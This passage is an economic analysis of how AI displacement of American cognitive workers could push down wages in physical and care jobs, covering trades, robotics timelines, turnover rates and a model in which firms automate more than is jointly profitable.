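If a fifth of cognitive jobs disappeared, 11.7 million people would need other work, a number equal to 16 percent of those now in physical and in-person jobs. Employers would take on that many more people only if pay fell or they needed more work done. The table shows how far pay would have to fall if demand did not grow. The elasticity here is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by one percent.

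| Elasticity of demand for workers | Fall in pay if a fifth of cognitive workers move | Fall in pay if half move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 49% |
| 1 | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 7% | 15% |

In the middle row, with a fifth displaced, typical pay in physical and in-person work drops from $43,000 to $37,000. The displaced workers lose about $44,000 a year each, or $510 billion in total. The 74 million people who already had those jobs lose about $5,900 each, or $440 billion in total. Nearly half of the lost pay would be lost by cleaners, drivers and carers whom AI had not replaced, though some of it would go to their customers through lower prices.

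Demand would probably grow, because cheaper legal advice and software would leave customers with more to spend on kitchens and restaurant meals. Pay would hold steady only if employers wanted 16 percent more physical and in-person workers at the old wage. Total American employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), so growth of 16 percent is plausible over fifteen years but hard to imagine over three.

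### Skilled trades and care

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections help to compare the occupations displaced workers might enter, but they cannot show that those workers would find jobs, because they assume full employment in 2035. In a technical note, the bureau (2026) writes that it also assumes technology will advance at its historical rate, and that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster.

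Construction and repair provide 14 million jobs with median pay of about $58,000, the highest of any physical work. Electricians have particularly good prospects because data centres need wiring and the power grid needs upgrading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* puts their number at 821,000 in 2025 and their median pay at $63,190, and projects 72,700 openings a year. If displaced cognitive workers took every opening for ten years, leaving none for school leavers, they would fill 727,000 places, enough for 6 percent of the 11.7 million.

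Training as an electrician takes four or five years, and most states require a licence. Apprentices are paid while they learn, but less than qualified electricians. The job involves kneeling in cramped spaces and lifting up to 50 pounds, which would put off many 55-year-old accountants.

Care is larger and easier to enter. Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and a new aide usually needs little formal training. As the population ages, the bureau expects private health care and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs by 2035, or 37 percent of all new jobs. Those jobs would cover less than a fifth of the 11.7 million. The median wage in health care support is only $37,180. Registered nurses average $101,420, but nursing requires years of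 study and a licence.

A shortage of other workers could leave more jobs open to displaced cognitive workers. Indeed Hiring Lab expects more Americans to leave the labour market and fewer to enter it through 2040, and notes that immigration, a steady source of workers for construction and health care, has slowed sharply. But old people's need for help creates jobs only if families, insurers or the government can pay for it.

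### AI infrastructure, oversight and the human touch

Building and running AI systems will create far fewer jobs than AI could displace. The bureau projects 120,400 new jobs by 2035 in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, and 58,800 in utilities. Together, that is enough jobs for 1.5 percent of the 11.7 million. Data centres need many more workers during construction, but that work ends when the building is finished. The bureau also projects 926,700 new jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI research and consulting. Most of that is cognitive work, which AI could do in this scenario.

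Checking AI's work would suit displaced professionals better, since they already know what good work looks like. The number of jobs depends on how much one person can check. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. At that ratio, four of the five engineers lose their jobs unless customers want five times as much software. The paper also cites research by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating people to oversee AI properly becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Someone who finds one error in a thousand documents has little reason to read the next thousand carefully. A law that required a human reviewer, as for mammograms, would protect few jobs unless it also limited each reviewer's workload.

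Some customers will want a person to serve them even when a machine could do the job. Food service has 13.8 million jobs, with a median wage of $34,130, and personal care and service has 4.5 million, with a median wage of $35,110. People can learn many of these jobs quickly. Only part of this employment is safe from automation, because a diner who wants a human waiter may not care whether a person washes the dishes. Demand also depends on customers' incomes, and office workers who lose their jobs will probably eat out less.

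Teaching, with 9.8 million jobs, pays better and may keep its human staff because parents want an adult in the room. But the number of children limits how many teachers schools need, and the bureau projected that education jobs would grow by only 0.6 percent from 2024 to 2034.

### How long robots would leave these jobs alone

Physical jobs can take in displaced workers only while robots cannot do them or cost more than people. The exposure categories are little help in judging how long that will last, because most of the underlying measures concern language models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that low exposure does not make an occupation safe from future technology.

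Robots are likely to reach some jobs much sooner than others. Factories can arrange the work to suit the machine, and the bureau expects automated machinery to reduce production jobs slightly by 2035. Transport is the largest group of physical jobs, at 14.2 million, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. The bureau still projects 3.1 percent growth in transportation and warehousing, because online shopping means more deliveries.

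Repair work in old buildings should take longer to automate than work on new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics observes that wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an existing one, where faulty parts can be hard to reach. This is probably true for robots too, so new data centres, which now create work for electricians, could be among the first places where robots replace them. Care in people's homes is also hard to automate, because every home is different and a mistake while lifting a frail patient can cause serious injury.

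Robots could also hold down pay before they replace many people. Suppose a care robot costs $42,000 a year, including repairs and electricity, and works 4,000 hours. If it is half as fast as a person, it does 2,000 hours' worth of human work at $21 an hour, so an aide earning $18 an hour is cheaper. If engineers double its speed, the cost falls to $10.50 an hour, and no full-time aide who does the same work can earn more than about $22,000 a year. The care job a displaced office worker could fall back on would then pay much less, even if few homes had a robot yet.

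Robots take time to manufacture, which gives workers some protection. If factories built a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, there would be 31 million robots after five years. If each did one person's work, there would be enough to do all 74 million physical and in-person jobs during the seventh year. Someone who started a five-year apprenticeship at the beginning of the first year would have little more than a year of qualified work before that point. These production figures are hypothetical, but they show why slow training is a greater risk if robotics improves quickly. AI that matched engineers could speed up robot design.

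### How far retirement and turnover could go

Employers can shrink an occupation without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* distinguishes people who retire or otherwise leave the labour force from those who move to another occupation. It excludes people who change employers within an occupation, because their moves create no net openings.

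For 2016–26, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 4.7 percent of workers would leave the labour force each year and 6.4 percent would change occupation. In office and administrative support, it now expects about 1.7 million openings a year from workers who leave permanently, equal to 9 percent of the group's jobs.

If a share r of workers leaves each year and nobody replaces them, shrinking the workforce by a share c takes ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − r) years.

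| Yearly departures | Years to cut 20% | Years to cut 50% | Years to cut 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1%: all exits and changes of occupation | 1.9 | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| 9%: office and administrative support | 2.4 | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4.7%: exits from the labour force only | 4.6 | 14.4 | 33.4 |
| 3%: a lower exit rate | 7.3 | 22.8 | 52.8 |

The first two rows are a good guide when a single occupation declines, such as bank teller, and its workers can move to others. If AI hits most cognitive occupations at once, a bookkeeper who becomes an office manager has only moved from one shrinking group to another. The third row is then a better guide, though even that may be optimistic for professionals. In the bureau's model, a woman in her late fifties with a bachelor's degree has a 2.2 percent chance of leaving the labour force each year if she is a manager and 2.0 percent if she works in computing. Younger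 professionals usually have even lower exit rates. People also stay in their jobs when there are few others to move to, so fewer would change occupation at the time employers most wanted them to.

If AI let employers halve cognitive employment in five years, the cognitive workforce would have to shrink by 13 percent a year. People leaving the labour force would account for 4.7 points of that. The remaining cuts would displace about 4.8 million people in the first year, nearly twice as many as the whole economy has recently displaced in a year. At the same exit rate, physical and in-person jobs would have about 3.5 million openings a year from people leaving the labour force. Even if displaced workers filled all of these openings, about 1.3 million would still be without a job unless employers created new ones.

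Avoiding layoffs also does not help entrants. Normally, 4.7 percent of cognitive workers leave cognitive work each year, which creates about 2.7 million openings. A hiring freeze would close all of these to young people.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a small labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, its arrival left 12.2 fewer people employed. Employment still fell by 5.0 when dismissals were too expensive to be worthwhile, because firms filled many openings with AI. Of the 21.5 workers dismissed in an average run, 17.6 had jobs again by the end. Unemployment was up by as much as 9.1 percentage points soon after AI arrived. The increase later narrowed to 2.9 points, then ended at 4.5. The parameters are invented and wages cannot adjust, so these numbers are not forecasts.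 But the simulation illustrates how the first few years could be much worse than the eventual outcome, and how a ban on layoffs could leave job seekers without work.

### How fast AI might arrive at work

If the most aggressive forecasts are right, turnover will have almost no time to reduce the number of cognitive workers. "AI 2027", a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes superhuman AI by the end of 2027, little more than a year from now. At 4.7 percent a year, retirement and other exits would remove about one in twenty cognitive workers by then.

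Employers take time to adopt a system even after it is good enough. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers have to work out how to fit it into their business. AT&T took six decades to replace its manual exchanges, but AI software will probably be adopted faster because it needs no new telephones or exchange buildings. The Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 are a closer comparison. Their employment shortfall in exposed occupations grew by roughly 10 percentage points a year, reaching 25 percent by late 2025. That yearly growth is close to the turnover rate for American office workers.

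Some employers have moved faster. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The Danish pace is better evidence of what typical firms do, but it reflects the weaker AI of 2023 to 2025. If AI soon became as capable as the "AI 2027" scenario describes, ordinary delays in adoption might spread the change over five or ten years, which would still be too fast for retirements alone to absorb.

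### When one firm's workers are another firm's customers

Rapid layoffs could also reduce spending, which would leave fewer jobs for displaced workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model why firms would continue the layoffs even if they foresaw this. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in labour costs, while every firm in the sector shares the loss of that worker's spending.

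Suppose ten identical firms pay workers $50,000 a year, and AI can do a worker's tasks for $15,000. A firm saves $35,000 for each job it automates. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their old income through new jobs or benefits, so each loses $35,000. Workers spend half of their income on the sector's products, so the sector loses $17,500 in sales for each job automated. A firm with a tenth of the market bears only $1,750 of that loss, so it still gains $33,250.

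Each further task is harder to automate, so the firm eventually stops automating. Here w is the wage, s the saving per job, N the number of firms, λ the share of income that workers spend in the sector, η the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, and k the rate at which automation gets harder. Each automated job reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. A firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, but the firms would earn the most together if each automated only (s − ℓ)/k. The next table uses the same example, with k equal to $50,000.

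| Share of lost income recovered | Jobs each firm automates | Share that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 70% | 68.5% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

If 30 percent is recovered, automating 35 percent of jobs would raise each firm's yearly profit by about $3,060 for every job it started with, while automating 66.5 percent would raise it by only $580. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales. An agreement among the firms to limit automation would fail for the same reason. More competition makes the problem worse, while a monopolist would choose the more profitable rate because it would bear the whole loss in sales.

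If displaced workers ended up with more than their old income, each layoff would add to other firms' sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention jobs in data centres and energy as one way workers could gain income, but consider this outcome unlikely because of how much displaced workers have lost in the past. Pay in the jobs discussed above also suggests it is unlikely. A worker who moves from a cognitive job with typical pay of $81,000 to a physical or in-person job with typical pay of $43,000 recovers 53 percent of their old income, or 46 percent if an inflow of workers lowers pay in the new job to $37,000.

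In the model, a universal basic income raises living standards but does not change how much firms automate, because they receive the same extra sales whether or not they lay anyone off. A tax on profits also leaves automation unchanged. Wage insurance and successful retraining help by raising the share of income workers recover. A tax of $15,750 on each automated job, equal to the loss a firm imposes on the other nine firms, would bring automation down to 35 percent. To collect it, a government would have to decide what counts as an automated job, which is hard when AI does part of many people's work.

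The result depends on strong assumptions. The basic model has one sector and identical firms, wages stay fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the sector's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that falling wages and spending by owners both narrow the gap between the two rates of automation, but neither reliably closes it. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others.

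The main objection is that money saved on wages stays in the economy. Customers may get it through lower prices, or owners may spend or invest it, which creates sales and jobs in other industries. In the basic model, firms produce and sell the same quantity however much they automate, so weaker spending only lowers prices. The losses are in money rather than in goods, and people who keep their incomes can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure understates the gains in real consumption when AI is more productive. A central bank could also cut interest rates to support spending.

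This is a serious objection to the claim that owners as a group would lose, but it is less reassuring for displaced workers, because the new spending may go to different places and pay for work that needs different skills. If an insurance company replaces its claims staff and its shareholders invest the savings in data centres in another state, the cafés near its old office still lose customers, just as the former claims staff start asking them for work.
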